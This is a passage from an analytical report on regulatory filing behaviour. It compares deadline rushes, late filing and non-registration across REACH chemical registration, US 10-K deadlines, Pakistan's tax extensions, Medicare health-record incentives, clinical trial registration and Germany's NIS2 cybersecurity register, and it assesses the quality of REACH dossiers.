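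The model describes individual people, and its β = 0.9 is an illustrative value, not an estimate for companies. A company could behave the same way if the manager who decides this year will have moved on before the consequences of delay are felt. But companies also have compliance calendars and outside lawyers to help them keep to a plan.

### Waiting for guidance, data and other firms

The basic formula assumes that a firm can file today and that filing will cost the same next month. Often neither is true.

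A firm that files before the regulator has explained its requirements may have to do the work twice. Respondents raised this concern repeatedly when Defra, the UK's environment department, consulted on moving the registration deadlines for the country's version of REACH. According to Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2025), they wanted details of a planned new registration model before they committed resources. Most of the 210 responses came from businesses, including 101 with 250 or more employees. These businesses had an obvious interest in later deadlines, and the consultation recorded their stated views rather than when they filed.

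A firm may also wait so that it can copy other firms' filings. In the same consultation, 70% of respondents preferred a timetable with two years between deadlines, and one reason they gave was that they could learn from the earlier rounds. Even a small saving matters. If the firm in the illustration expected other firms' filings to cut its own costs by 5% within a month, the limit on D would rise from €2,390 to about €7,270. The evidence for copying is thin because it is only a stated preference.

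A firm that depends on a partner, by contrast, has no choice but to wait. Under REACH, a member of a joint registration cannot file before its lead registrant. CIRS (2010), which represents non-EU manufacturers, reported just after the first deadline that most Chinese registrants held no test data. They had to buy a "letter of access" to the lead's data, and by the time they learned the price, it was often too late to prepare a separate dossier. Registering a substance in the top tonnage band cost about €50,000 on average. CIRS was arguing for lower and more transparent fees, so it had a reason to stress its clients' weak position, but the REACH rules do create this dependence.

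### US annual reports

Company reports in the United States are a useful comparison because the duty recurs every year and no firm expects the government to abolish it before the next deadline. Listed companies must file an annual report, Form 10-K, within a fixed number of days after their financial year ends. *The timeliness of 10-K filings, early filers, and effects of filing deadline changes* (Brooks, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) examined filings from 1997 to 2018 and found that firms tend to file around the deadline. CXO Advisory, an investment research service, summarises a study of roughly 1,500 larger companies between 2007 and 2018, in which about half filed within a few days of a deadline. Firms evidently file close to the deadline even when there is almost no chance that the duty will be abolished first.

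Some firms may wait because they need the time. A company can't file until its accountants, lawyers, actuaries, audit committee and board have all finished their parts, as Brooks, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *The timeliness of 10-K filings, financial performance, and stock returns*.

In *Acceleration of Periodic Report Filing Dates* (2002), the Securities and Exchange Commission planned to cut the filing deadline for larger companies from 90 days to 75 and then 60, over three years. Brooks and colleagues (2021) found that the deadline changes increased the number of early filers and left the proportion of late filers unchanged. If these companies had needed all 90 days, more of them should have filed late. At least some could therefore work faster, though they may have spent more on staff or better software to do so.

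The early filers also fit the formula. Before the deadlines changed, they were mostly shell companies, dormant companies and trusts, which had little to report and so a tiny C. Large companies in good financial health joined them later. The formula leaves out the motive to delay bad news. In the 2024 paper, firms with good earnings file early and firms with worsening results file late. That motive applies to annual reports, but hardly to a form that asks for a company's address and owners.

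Share prices give a rough idea of the cost of missing a deadline. NYU's Stern School of Business summarises a study of companies that told the SEC their quarterly reports would be late. If a company then filed within the extra time allowed, its shares fell by slightly over 2% in the five days after filing. Shares of companies that also missed the extended deadline fell by more than 4%. These figures probably overstate the cost of lateness itself, since investors may have been reacting to the trouble that caused the delay.

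### When governments move the deadline

*Do Deadline Extensions Encourage Tax Filing?* (Chattha, 2020) uses Pakistan's frequent extensions of its tax filing deadlines to measure how filers responded. The data cover all 11.36 million income tax returns filed for 2007 to 2017. In those years the tax authority granted 31 extensions to individuals and unincorporated businesses, an average of 66 extra days a year, but only three to companies. Chattha used companies as a comparison group and controlled for fixed differences between filers and between years.

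Extensions averaged 23 days. With each one, individuals filed about 20 days later and unincorporated businesses about 16 days later, using 88% and 70% of the extra time. The share of individuals who missed even the final date also rose by 4.5 percentage points with each extension. Extensions had almost no effect on whether individuals filed at all and made unincorporated businesses slightly less likely to file, although the authority had justified them by saying that people needed more time.

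Over the whole period, the share of individuals filing by the original date fell from around 80% to under 20%. The share of companies filing by the original date dipped only in the three years when they too got an extension, then recovered. Companies apparently did not come to expect extensions after occasionally getting one.

Chattha's evidence that individuals learned to expect extensions is weaker than these trends suggest. People filed about 11 days later in the year after an extension. But in later years officials may have granted extensions because few people had filed, which would reverse cause and effect. When Chattha restricted the data to 2007–2011, before this was a serious concern, the effect disappeared for individuals, though not for unincorporated businesses. Individuals may take several years to learn, or the result from the full data may be partly spurious. Chattha also had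 no data from before 2007 to check whether companies and individuals had been following similar trends.

The UK's version of REACH bears more directly on registration. When Great Britain left the EU system at the end of 2020, firms had to register substances with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), even if they had already registered them with ECHA. The government has moved the deadlines three times, once before the exit and twice after it.

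| Year of decision | First deadline | Second deadline | Third deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | October 2021, for all substances | | |
| 2020 | October 2023 | October 2025 | October 2027 |
| 2023 | October 2026 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
| 2026 | October 2029 | October 2030 | October 2031 |

The dates come from Defra's response and from *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The regulations took effect on 6 August 2026, 82 days before the first deadline would have fallen, but firms had earlier warning because Defra had proposed the change in July 2025 and confirmed its plan that December. A committee of MPs debated the draft for 18 minutes, and no party opposed it, according to Hansard's *Draft REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

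The cost of registering was the main reason for the last two postponements. Defra estimated it at about £2 billion across the industry, mostly because firms would have to obtain data from their former EU partners. In 2023 the environmental charity CHEM Trust warned that there was "little to prevent further delays". Defra replied that keeping the October 2023 deadline could make firms spend heavily on full registrations when the requirements were likely to change. That reply gave firms good reason to raise their estimates of p.

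Waiting would have been the right decision. The minister, Emma Hardy, told the MPs in June 2026 that the new model aimed to cut the one-off cost by about 70%. If a firm faced a £100,000 bill in October 2023 and waited, and the new model delivers the average saving, the firm will pay £30,000 in October 2029, worth about £22,500 in 2023 at the discount rate used above. A firm that had bought all its data for the original date would have spent the full £100,000, more than four times as much.

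Part of the saving may not last. The new model requires less data up front but strengthens the regulator's power to ask individual businesses for more later, according to the UK government's *Summary of responses and government response*.

Firms can benefit from a later deadline even if the requirements stay the same. The RPC's *Extension of the UK REACH Submission Deadlines* (2026), an opinion from the committee that reviews the government's impact assessments, reports a net benefit of £83 million from the latest change, largely because firms would pay later. That estimate leaves out the savings from the new model. The committee suggested that Defra also consider the likelihood of another extension and the position of businesses that had already started to comply. None of these documents gives the number of such businesses, so the UK record doesn't show how many firms waited because of the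 financial benefit.

It also gives a rough check on the 2% a month. Over about seven years, firms due in the first round received postponements of two, three and three years and the promise of a 70% cut. Spread evenly over that time, this relief is worth about 1.3% of the cost per month, which would put the limit on D at about €1,700. The 2% in the illustration is therefore somewhat high, even for a system that moved its deadlines three times.

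In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to have an outside auditor vouch for their financial controls. The SEC initially exempted small companies and then repeatedly delayed their compliance date, and in 2010 Congress made the exemption permanent (Dharmapala 2023, *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*). A small company that had paid for the audit early would have gained no legal benefit from it.

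Expected relief cannot fully explain late filing, though. The EU kept its 2010, 2013 and 2018 REACH deadlines, and filings still bunched up before the first and the last.

### Measuring the excess

Some firms would have filed in the last month even without a deadline, so a large number of filings that month does not by itself show that the deadline caused a rush. To measure the excess mass, researchers need a *counterfactual*, an estimate of how many filings there would have been without the deadline.

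The result depends heavily on how many dossiers firms would have filed without a deadline. The 44% excess for the 2010 REACH round assumes that dossiers would have kept arriving at the rate of the previous two months. If many joint data packages were due to be finished in November anyway, and filings would have risen to 400 a day without a deadline, the excess would be only 27%.

Economists developed the standard method for thresholds of size, and Dharmapala's study shows how it works. Several US rules, including the auditor requirement, apply only to companies with a *public float* of at least $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares that insiders do not hold. Dharmapala collected it from annual reports for 1993 to 2015 and proceeded in four steps:

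1. Sort the observations into bins $1 million wide, from $50 million to $150 million.
2. Set aside the bins near the threshold, from $66 million to $83 million.
3. Fit a smooth curve, a fifth-order polynomial, to the remaining bins.
4. Use the curve to estimate how many observations the omitted bins would have held without the threshold, and compare this with the actual number.

For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million. The actual number was 151 (13%) higher. Dharmapala found no detectable excess before the Act, and almost all of the later excess came from 2003 to 2009.

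The method assumes that the distribution would be smooth without the rule. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) tested this assumption for thresholds at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. They found bunching below each threshold while its rules were in force, but not before or after, and not at arbitrary values where no rule applied. Their main counterfactual was the distribution in years without the rule, which requires less guesswork than a fitted curve.

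Deadlines rarely allow such a clean comparison. A company has a public float whether or not a rule refers to it, but most firms would never register without a registration law. A spike before a deadline could include both firms that put off filing and firms that would have filed later or not at all if the law had let them. The best substitute is a deadline that changes for only some filers, as in Pakistan.

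### Staying below a threshold

Firms that bunch before a deadline still file, so the register shows their filings crowded into the last weeks. It has no record of firms that avoid the duty to file by bunching below a size threshold.

Some thresholds determine both when a firm must file and what it must provide. CIRS reported that some Chinese exporters lowered their tonnage band because of the price of data. A firm that cut its exports of an ordinary substance from just over 1,000 tonnes a year to just under could also move from the 2010 deadline to the 2013 one. In the United States, the $75 million line decides both how soon a company must file its annual report and whether it needs the extra audit, so we cannot tell from bunching there which of the two duties companies wanted to avoid.

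The amount of bunching alone also doesn't show what a rule costs. Estimating that requires knowing how much it costs a company to shrink its float. Ewens and colleagues used an estimate from earlier research on the cost of replacing shares with debt, and concluded that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. Dharmapala, studying only the $75 million threshold, doubted that the burden was large and argued that the cost of shrinking the float is not readily observable, so limited bunching could mean either that the rules are cheap or that avoiding them is expensive.

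About half of REACH pre-registrations and about half of full dossiers arrived in the last two or three weeks before their deadlines, even though pre-registering took little work and preparing a dossier took a lot. A late rush is therefore poor evidence that a filing is burdensome.

### Telling the causes apart

Firms can file on the same day for different reasons. A present-biased firm (β = 0.9) that puts the monthly chance of relief at 2% waits until D reaches €13,500. An unbiased firm that puts the chance at about 13% would wait until almost the same point. Each kind of data can rule out only some of the explanations.

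| Data | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated counts before one deadline (REACH) | Whether filing sped up near the deadline | Which cause was at work |
| Separate dates for lead and member filings | Whether members were waiting for their leads | Why the leads filed when they did |
| A deadline shortened for some firms (US annual reports) | Whether firms needed all the time they had | Whether they used the slack to save money or out of present bias |
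| Extensions for some filers only (Pakistan) | Whether lack of time was the obstacle | Whether filers learned to expect extensions, or officials extended because few had filed |
| Repeated postponements (UK REACH) | How much a firm gained by waiting | How many firms waited for that reason |
| Firm sizes around a threshold (US public float) | Whether firms avoided the duty | Anything about when firms file |

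About 10% of the filers in Chattha's data had to pay tax with their return, so they could earn interest on the money by filing late, but they delayed no more than the others. This fits the illustration, where interest explains only €400 of the €2,390.

To detect present bias, a researcher would need to know what filing cost in each month. The naive firm in the earlier example pays €127,000 for a filing that would have cost €100,000 three months earlier. A firm without present bias or any hope of relief would do this only if it discounted the future by more than 8.5% a month, far above an ordinary cost of borrowing. CIRS's figure of €50,000 per substance is an average, so it cannot show whether prices rose as the 2010 deadline approached.

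## Health records, clinical trials and recent registers

A company that missed a REACH deadline could no longer legally sell its chemical. Other schemes have relied on cash payments, access to medical journals, or fines that the regulator was slow to impose. Comparing these schemes with REACH gives some idea of whether filings bunch up only when a firm's sales are at stake.

Missed or crowded deadlines can mean three different things. In a *rush*, many firms file just before the deadline. With *widespread lateness*, many file after it. With a *failure to register*, firms that the law covers never file. One register can have all three problems. A regulator can detect a rush from its dated filing counts, and lateness if it keeps counting after the deadline. To detect a failure to register, it must know how many firms the law covers, and often it has only an estimate.

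### Paying doctors to report

A 2009 US law set up payments to encourage doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and from 2015 doctors who had not adopted them received lower fees. *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2017) is the federal health department's audit of the payments that Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, made to doctors, dentists and other individual professionals.

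To qualify, a professional had to make "meaningful use" of certified software. This generally meant meeting every core measure, such as sending more than 40% of eligible prescriptions electronically, and five of ten optional measures. The professional entered the figures on a government website and attested to them. This was a self-declaration, meaning that the regulator accepted it without independent evidence, but the professional had to keep supporting documents for six years.

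The maximum payment depended on the year in which a professional first qualified.

| First year of payment | Maximum total | Loss from starting a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $43,720 | $240 |
| 2012 | $43,480 | $5,260 |
| 2013 | $38,220 | $14,700 |
| 2014 | $23,520 | $23,520, plus lower fees from 2015 |

These totals reflect a 2% budget cut that began in 2013. Without it, professionals who started in 2011 or 2012 could each have received up to $44,000. When the programme opened, a doctor could therefore wait a year and lose only the interest. After 2012, each year's delay cost thousands of dollars and the cost kept rising, whereas REACH created the opposite incentive.

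The payment totals are weak evidence that many professionals used the free year. By June 2014 Medicare had made 485,499 payments to 250,470 people, an average of 1.9 each. Someone who qualified every year from 2011 would have received about three payments by then, and someone who started in 2012 about two. The average fits a typical start in 2012, but it would also fit if some people started earlier and dropped out.

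The rules also limited when people could file. In the first year, a professional reported on any 90 consecutive days. In later years the report had to cover the whole calendar year, so nobody could file before 1 January of the next one. After the first year, then, most filings were bound to arrive in the same few weeks, even if no one procrastinated. The auditors checked whether the attestations were true but not when they arrived, so their work doesn't show whether there was a rush.

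They drew a random sample of 100 professionals, leaving out those whom a contractor had already audited, and asked for the records behind each attestation. Fourteen fell short:

- Twelve could not document at least one measure. Six of them had no security risk assessment, four could not show that they had produced a required list of patients, and three lacked patient data (one person had two of these gaps).
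- One had reported on 90 days in a year that required twelve months.
- One had held under 20% of patient visits at a location with certified software, when the minimum was 50%.

From this the auditors estimated that $729 million, or 12% of the $6.1 billion paid, had gone to professionals who did not qualify. With a sample of only 100, the true share of professionals who fell short could plausibly be from 8% to 22%. A missing document also does not prove a false statement, because some doctors may have done a risk assessment and lost the paperwork. The auditors' count does not separate them from doctors who never did one.

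Medicare automatically checked for duplicate payments and compared filers with lists of deaths and valid provider numbers. These checks could not detect a missing risk assessment, and they missed some simpler errors. Medicare made 471 payments at the wrong year's rate, worth $2.3 million, because its system had no rule for people who switched from a parallel programme. It also paid $11,760 to someone who had died during the reporting period.

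The agency that runs Medicare replied that it already audited the filers it considered risky. The HHS Office of Inspector General answered that those audits were not catching errors like the ones in the sample, and it still recommended random checks. Paying people to file attracts claims from some who do not qualify. Those claims can be complete and on time, so counting claims does not show how many are invalid.

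### The medical journals' deadline

In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that from 13 September 2005 its member journals would not consider a clinical trial for publication unless its sponsor had registered it publicly. The rule had no legal force. US law already required registration, but only for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions conducted under an investigational new drug application, the filing that permits tests of an unapproved drug.

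Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, compared the contents of the main US registry on 20 May and 11 October. The number of trials rose by 73% in under five months, from 13,153 to 22,714, whereas the first 13,000 had taken about five years. Most of the increase came just before and after the rule took effect on 13 September.

Most of the additions were interventional trials, in which researchers assign a treatment and do not merely observe patients.

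| Who registered the interventional trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | 13% |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | 129% |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | nearly eighteenfold |

One would expect this pattern if the threat to publication drove the increase. Academic researchers depend on publishing and had registered very few trials before. Federal agencies had already registered thousands, so they probably had fewer left to add.

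The company figures are a better test, because they separate trials under an investigational new drug application from other trials. No US law required companies to register the other trials, and they had registered only 77 of them by May. By October they had registered 1,348, evidently because of the editors' rule.

The study has no comparison group, and companies were under other pressure that summer. Undisclosed safety problems with the drugs Paxil and Vioxx had caused a public outcry, and members of Congress had introduced bills to require wider registration. But neither would explain why registrations spiked around 13 September. Zarin later credited the editors' announcement with setting off "the avalanche of registration", according to *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*.

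Registrations stayed high for a short time after the deadline. Sponsors that registered a few days late may have thought the risk was small, since editors would check only when a paper was submitted, perhaps years later. Zarin and colleagues could not say how many trials remained unregistered because nobody knew how many trials there were.

They also examined two fields in the entries. One was the name of the treatment, where some companies had written "investigational drug" or something equally vague, which met the legal requirement to fill in the field. The share of company entries with vague names fell from 10% in May (198 of 2,026) to 2% in October (84 of 4,415). Only 15 of the 2,389 entries that companies added in between were vague, so most of the vague entries left in October were old ones that nobody had corrected. Merck accounted for much of the improvement, going from 120 vague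 entries out of 132 to one out of 184.

The search detected only obvious placeholders. It would have counted an entry of just "antibiotic" as specific, so the true share of uninformative names was probably higher than 2%.

The other field was the primary outcome measure, the main result a trial is designed to detect. The journals required it, but the registry left it optional for companies. Companies filled it in for 76% of the trials they added, though the rate varied widely between firms. Pfizer completed it for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. Novartis accounted for more than a third of the blanks.

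Even when companies filled in the primary outcome field, the entry was often of little use. One of the researchers graded 657 entries from the ten largest drug companies and found that 31% gave both a specific measure and a time for measuring it, such as deaths from any cause at 30 days. Another 17% were vague, such as "clinical response", and the rest lacked either a precise measure or a time. Including trials with the field left blank, only about a fifth of the trials these ten companies added had a fully specified primary outcome.

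The registry's staff rejected entries with missing mandatory fields, but Ripple, Tse and Zarin (2005) explained in *ClinicalTrials.gov Scope Expanded* that only the journals' editors could decide whether an entry would satisfy the journals. The editors, writing as the ICMJE (2005), complained that many entries gave no meaningful information in key fields and warned that they would treat such registrations as inadequate.

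That warning came in May 2005, just as the study period began, and may well explain why drug names became more specific even during a rush. The study did not compare entries from the busiest weeks with earlier ones, so it cannot show how the rush itself affected their quality.

### Germany's cybersecurity register

NIS2 is an EU directive that sets minimum cybersecurity standards for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. The German law implementing it took effect on 6 December 2025. It covers more than 29,500 companies, about five times as many as the previous rules, according to DLA Piper (2026). These companies had to register with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) by 6 March 2026. SKW Schwarz noted that the BSI's portal opened on 6 January. That left companies 59 days to file, a week more than New York has given AI developers.

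About 4,500 organisations had registered by mid-February and 11,500 by the deadline, over 4,000 of them in the final week, according to heise online's *BSI*. *Doch keine NIS2-Registrierungslücke; Kuriose Änderung am KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (Born, 2026) reports a total of 19,058 on 1 July, and *Ein Jahr NIS-2* (Löw, 2026) gives 20,141 for the end of September.

| Period in 2026 | New registrations | Days | Average per day |
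|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January to mid-February | about 4,500 | 40 | 110 |
| Mid-February to 27 February | about 3,000 | 12 | 250 |
| 27 February to 6 March (deadline) | over 4,000 | 7 | 570 |
| 6 March to 1 July | about 7,560 | 117 | 65 |
| 1 July to 30 September | 1,083 | 91 | 12 |

In the table, mid-February means 15 February. Germany had a rush, with firms registering about five times as fast in the last week as in the first 40 days. Lateness was also widespread, with some 8,600 organisations registering after the deadline. A few of these may have come under the law only after March, for instance because they had grown, but it is unlikely that thousands did.

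Many organisations may also have failed to register, depending on whether the estimate of 29,500 is right. If it is, 39% of the organisations registered on time, 29% registered late and 32% had still not registered at the end of September. If the law covers only the 20,141 that had registered by then, 57% registered on time and 43% registered late.

The German government leans towards the second view. In August it said that the figure in the draft law, 29,850, was only an estimate by the Federal Statistical Office from 2019–2022 data, and the interior ministry rejected the suggestion that registrations were far behind. ECHA also treated its 2018 shortfall as mostly harmless. Both authorities had an interest in the success of the law concerned.

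But the BSI has acted as though many organisations are missing. It has been contacting those it thinks should have registered, and in December 2026 it reported concrete steps towards fining some of them. According to Scherschel, in *21st BSI Security Congress*, BSI official Manuel Bach told the agency's annual congress that the BSI knew of several companies that had taken legal advice and deliberately stayed off the register. So some organisations are missing, though the number could be far below 9,000.

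The register may also include companies that the law does not cover. Plate reports in *Douglas Adams would love NIS2* that some companies registered as a precaution, as firms did on a far larger scale during REACH pre-registration. In the total count, each unnecessary entry offsets a company that should have registered but did not.

### Why so many German firms were late

Many firms did not know about the law. Bach cited a BSI study from late 2025 in which almost half of German companies had never heard the term "NIS-2". That figure includes many small companies that the law does not cover, so ignorance was probably less common among companies that had to register. Younes Ahmadzei surveyed small and medium-sized firms for a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich and found that many had begun to deal with the law only in early 2026.

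Others knew about it but were unsure whether it applied to them. Companies must work out for themselves whether they are covered because the BSI does not tell them, as Heuking's *NIS-2* (2026) warned before the deadline. Plate, a consultant who also leads an industry group on critical infrastructure, describes manufacturers that could not tell whether their products fell into the law's categories. Large corporate groups overlooked subsidiaries that provided IT services only to sister companies, although the law can cover such a subsidiary in its own right. By the end of September, users had opened the BSI's online self-test more than 560,000 times, nearly 30 times for every organisation on the register.

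Practical obstacles held up some of the rest. A company needed a digital certificate, part of which came by post, before it could open an account, and it had to list its public internet addresses. These steps could make a firm that started in the last week miss the deadline by days or weeks, but they can't explain a delay of months.

Firms also faced little risk of a fine at first. The maximum fine for not registering is €500,000, but the BSI indicated that it did not expect to impose fines at that stage, according to SKW Schwarz's *NIS2* (2026). D in the earlier formula therefore stayed low even after the deadline. Registration also brought firms little benefit. The regulator mainly uses it to identify which firms to supervise, so a company that had neglected its security had a reason to stay unnoticed.

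In June the BSI took a harder line, telling business associations that registrations were overdue and that it expected them by 31 July. Organisations that were still unsure could send in questions and would have six weeks to register after the BSI replied. The legal deadline had already passed, although some reports called these terms an extension.

The new date had little visible effect, since only 1,083 organisations registered between July and September, though some may have responded in late June, before the 1 July count. If firms had held back only because they did not fear fines, a sterner letter should have brought in more of them, unless they still doubted that the BSI would act. The low number could also mean that few firms were left to register, as the government believed, or that thousands did not know the letter applied to them.

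From 2027 the portal will include a question about when each organisation first came under the law, which will make late filing hard to hide. The question will help the BSI pursue late filers, but it could also put off firms that would otherwise have come forward late.

Another German register shows why some firms might expect to benefit from delay. A law of March 2026 on protecting critical infrastructure required operators to register by 17 July. An amendment published on 28 July removed that date without setting a new one, so operators that missed the deadline were late for only 11 days. Born quotes a critic, Manuel Atug, who pointed out that the change appeared in an act about fraudulent recognition of paternity. The government had not yet issued the regulation that defines which facilities count as critical, so many operators could not have been sure that they had to register.

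### Which conditions go with which outcome

| Scheme | Cost of missing the date | Rush | Lateness | Failure to register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH registration | Loss of the right to sell | About half of dossiers in the last 15 days (2010) | 3% more dossiers after the 2013 deadline | Disputed: 33,363 dossiers in 2018, against a forecast of up to 60,000 |
| US health records | Smaller payments, then lower fees | Not measured | Not measured | Not applicable: professionals could decline to take part |
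| Journals' trial rule | No publication in leading journals | Spike around the date | Some, since the spike continued past the date | Unknown, because nobody knew the number of trials |
| German NIS2 register | Possible fine, unlikely at first | Over a third of on-time registrations in the last week | 75% more registrations by the end of September | Disputed: up to a third |

Filings clustered near the deadline in all three schemes with usable counts, even though the penalties were very different, so a rush can happen without the threat of losing a market. Late filing varied much more between schemes. After the 2013 REACH deadline, late dossiers added 3% to the total in just over three months, while in Germany late registrations added 66% in just under four months.

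The REACH sales ban may explain part of this difference, but the schemes differed in other ways too. REACH registrants had years of notice, and most had pre-registered, so they knew the law applied to them and ECHA had their names. German firms had three months from the start of the law and had to find out for themselves that it covered them. Germany had lax enforcement, unaware firms and a short filing period all at once, and we cannot tell from the totals how much each contributed.

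Banks and other financial firms in Germany had to name their IT suppliers to the financial supervisor, BaFin, under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. Plate says they did this much faster than companies registered under NIS2, and credits strict supervision. He gives no counts, though, and BaFin also had the advantage of knowing who had to file, because it already licensed the banks. New York's AI register will have a similar advantage because its few filers are well known, but the fine for missing the deadline is small. None of the four schemes had both a small penalty and so few, well-known filers.

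Austria's registration period under the same EU directive, NIS2, ends on 4 January 2027, three days after the deadlines in New York and Illinois. The Austrian government expects the rules to cover about 4,000 organisations, according to a speech in the Austrian Bundesrat (2025), the upper house of parliament. On 4 December the chamber of commerce, WKÖ (2026), urged companies to check at once whether they had to register and warned of financial penalties. To distinguish a last-minute rush from late registration, the Austrian authorities would need to publish counts from shortly before the deadline, the day itself and several months later. They would also need a better estimate than Germany's of how many organisations must register.

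## Whether rushed filings are worse filings

Dossiers from the 2010 REACH round did very well on completeness but badly on compliance. In the last two months before the deadline, 98% passed the completeness check, and ECHA reported that the pass rate had risen throughout the year. By the end of 2013, the agency had also given 1,130 dossiers from that round a *compliance check*, in which experts review whether a filing's content meets the law. *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers* reports that 69% of them were non-compliant.

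Neither figure can show whether the rush did harm, although taken alone the first suggests that it did none and the second suggests that it did a great deal.

### What the two checks measure

Suppose the law requires a company to test whether its chemical harms reproduction. The company may skip the test if it can justify doing so, for example because someone has already tested a very similar chemical. Once it enters a justification in the right field, the dossier is complete. The compliance check covers whether the two chemicals are similar enough.

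A check for empty fields would miss most of the faults ECHA found. Some companies had described their substance's identity or composition poorly. Others had given weak reasons for leaving out required studies, or had left gaps in the chemical safety report, which assesses the risks of using the substance. A dossier could therefore pass the first check and fail the second without either result being wrong.

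The 98% pass rate also overstates how many late dossiers were in order. Only 80% of submissions in those two months passed the earlier administrative check, so about 78% would have passed both stages at the first attempt. A rejected firm could correct its dossier and resubmit it if it still had time.

The rising pass rate has several explanations besides careful late filers. Companies could check their dossiers before filing with a software tool ECHA released in December 2009, and firms and consultants presumably learned from early failures. The mix of dossiers also changed, since most filers after the September peak of lead registrants were members, who had less data of their own to get wrong. The figure may also leave out many of the last dossiers filed, because ECHA had until the end of February 2011 to check them.

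The completeness check was more lenient before 2016, when ECHA added manual checks in which staff confirm that a company's reason for skipping a test is at least relevant. ECHA then rechecked some older dossiers, and some that had counted as complete failed the stricter check. Braunschweiler reported in 2018 that companies had generally been able to supply what was missing, such as a study, but that ECHA had revoked some registrations.

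The 69% failure rate is higher than a random sample would give. ECHA chose some dossiers at random and others because an electronic screening had flagged them, and its director, Geert Dancet, said that most checks went to the dossiers with the most obvious shortcomings. But about 70% of the checks covered only part of a dossier, so ECHA could have missed faults elsewhere in the same file.

The 1,130 checks covered 5.7% of the dossiers above 100 tonnes, which implies a total of about 19,800. ECHA established faults in some 780 dossiers, or 4% of that total. The true share of faulty dossiers must be higher, but we cannot tell by how much because the published result doesn't separate the random checks from the others.

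### The German review

A broader review avoided most of the selection problem by examining 1,814 of the roughly 2,000 dossiers in scope. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) carried it out for UBA, the national environment agency. The dossiers covered substances made or imported in quantities of 1,000 tonnes or more a year. They came from lead registrants and from firms that had registered alone, so they contained the actual test data.

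*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) describes the three stages of the BfR's work. The BfR assessed each *endpoint*, a property on which the law requires data, such as toxicity to reproduction or breakdown in the environment.

1. In the screening, reviewers followed a decision tree to see whether the dossier contained an acceptable standard study. If the company had instead argued that it did not need one, they usually marked the endpoint "complex" and set it aside.
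2. In the formal check, they went back to many of those arguments and tested them against the conditions in the regulation. For example, a company relying on a similar chemical had to name a shared chemical structure, a shared breakdown product or a consistent pattern across the group.
3. In the refined check, they looked at arguments that combined several weaker pieces of evidence, and at some other cases that the second stage had not settled.

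In the first stage, 58% of the dossiers failed at least one of seven requirements and 27% failed two or more, according to UBA's *Chemicals Regulation REACH*. The BfR classed 42% as complex. If the two groups don't overlap, the screening cleared almost no dossiers on all seven requirements.

People also cite a much lower figure from this project, 24%. It comes from a different set of dossiers. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) assessed dossiers for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, most of which had the 2013 deadline. The reviewers screened 2,053 dossiers and put a random 500 through all the stages of the assessment.

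| | 1,000 tonnes or more | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Dossiers behind the final results | 1,814 | 500 |
| Latest submission date | March 2014 | March 2017 |
| Compliant, lowest to highest endpoint | 19–56% | 14–57% |
| Non-compliant, lowest to highest endpoint | 12–61% | 9–46% |
| No conclusion, lowest to highest endpoint | 12–61% | 11–76% |
| Dossiers failing on at least one endpoint | at least 61% | at least 46% |

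The last row follows from the worst endpoint. If 61% of dossiers failed on one property, at least 61% failed on something.

The 58% is a share of dossiers, while the 24% is the average share of endpoint entries that were non-compliant, so the drop from one to the other doesn't show that firms had improved. A dossier in the later review had eight entries, and one bad entry made it faulty. If each entry independently had a 24% chance of failing, 89% of dossiers would have at least one failure (1 − 0.76⁸). The real share is likely to be lower because faults probably cluster in careless dossiers, but it cannot be below 46%.

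The apparent improvement between the two deadlines in the last row may not mean that filings got better, because the law requires less data at lower tonnages and the BfR had changed its method in the meantime to reach a decision more often.

Neither review is directly comparable with ECHA's compliance checks. The German reviewers tested whether an argument for skipping a study met the formal conditions, without judging whether the science was sound, so their results may be too lenient. They also left an average of 31% of the entries in the second review undecided, and some of those may have been faulty too.

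The large share of undecided entries reflects how companies met the requirements. In the 2020 review, accepted standard tests on the registered substance covered only 12% of entries, while companies had used a substitute or given a reason for not testing in 57%. The most common substitute was data from a related chemical, and 61% of the arguments for using it passed the formal test. In most entries, then, companies argued that they did not need the standard study, and software cannot judge that kind of argument.

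### Later checks

ECHA has continued to find faults in most of the dossiers it selects. In 2018 it checked 286 registrations and asked for more information in 211 cases, or 74%, according to ECHA's *REACH data compliance needs to improve* (2019). Most of the checks again focused on substances of potential concern. For 2024, JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* reports 313 checks and 208 decisions requesting data. That is a ratio of 66%, but some decisions may have followed from checks begun in an earlier year.

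CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* reports over 10,000 dossiers evaluated and 1,198 decisions over five years. Dividing decisions by dossiers gives 12%, which understates the failure rate because one check can cover all the dossiers for a substance. In 2024, 313 checks covered almost 2,000 registrations, or more than six each. At that ratio, 10,000 dossiers would mean about 1,600 checks, roughly three quarters of which would have led to a decision. This conversion is rough, but it gives a rate much closer to the earlier results than 12%, which would have suggested a great improvement.

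The same ECHA report still lists data quality and the lack of timely updates as problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

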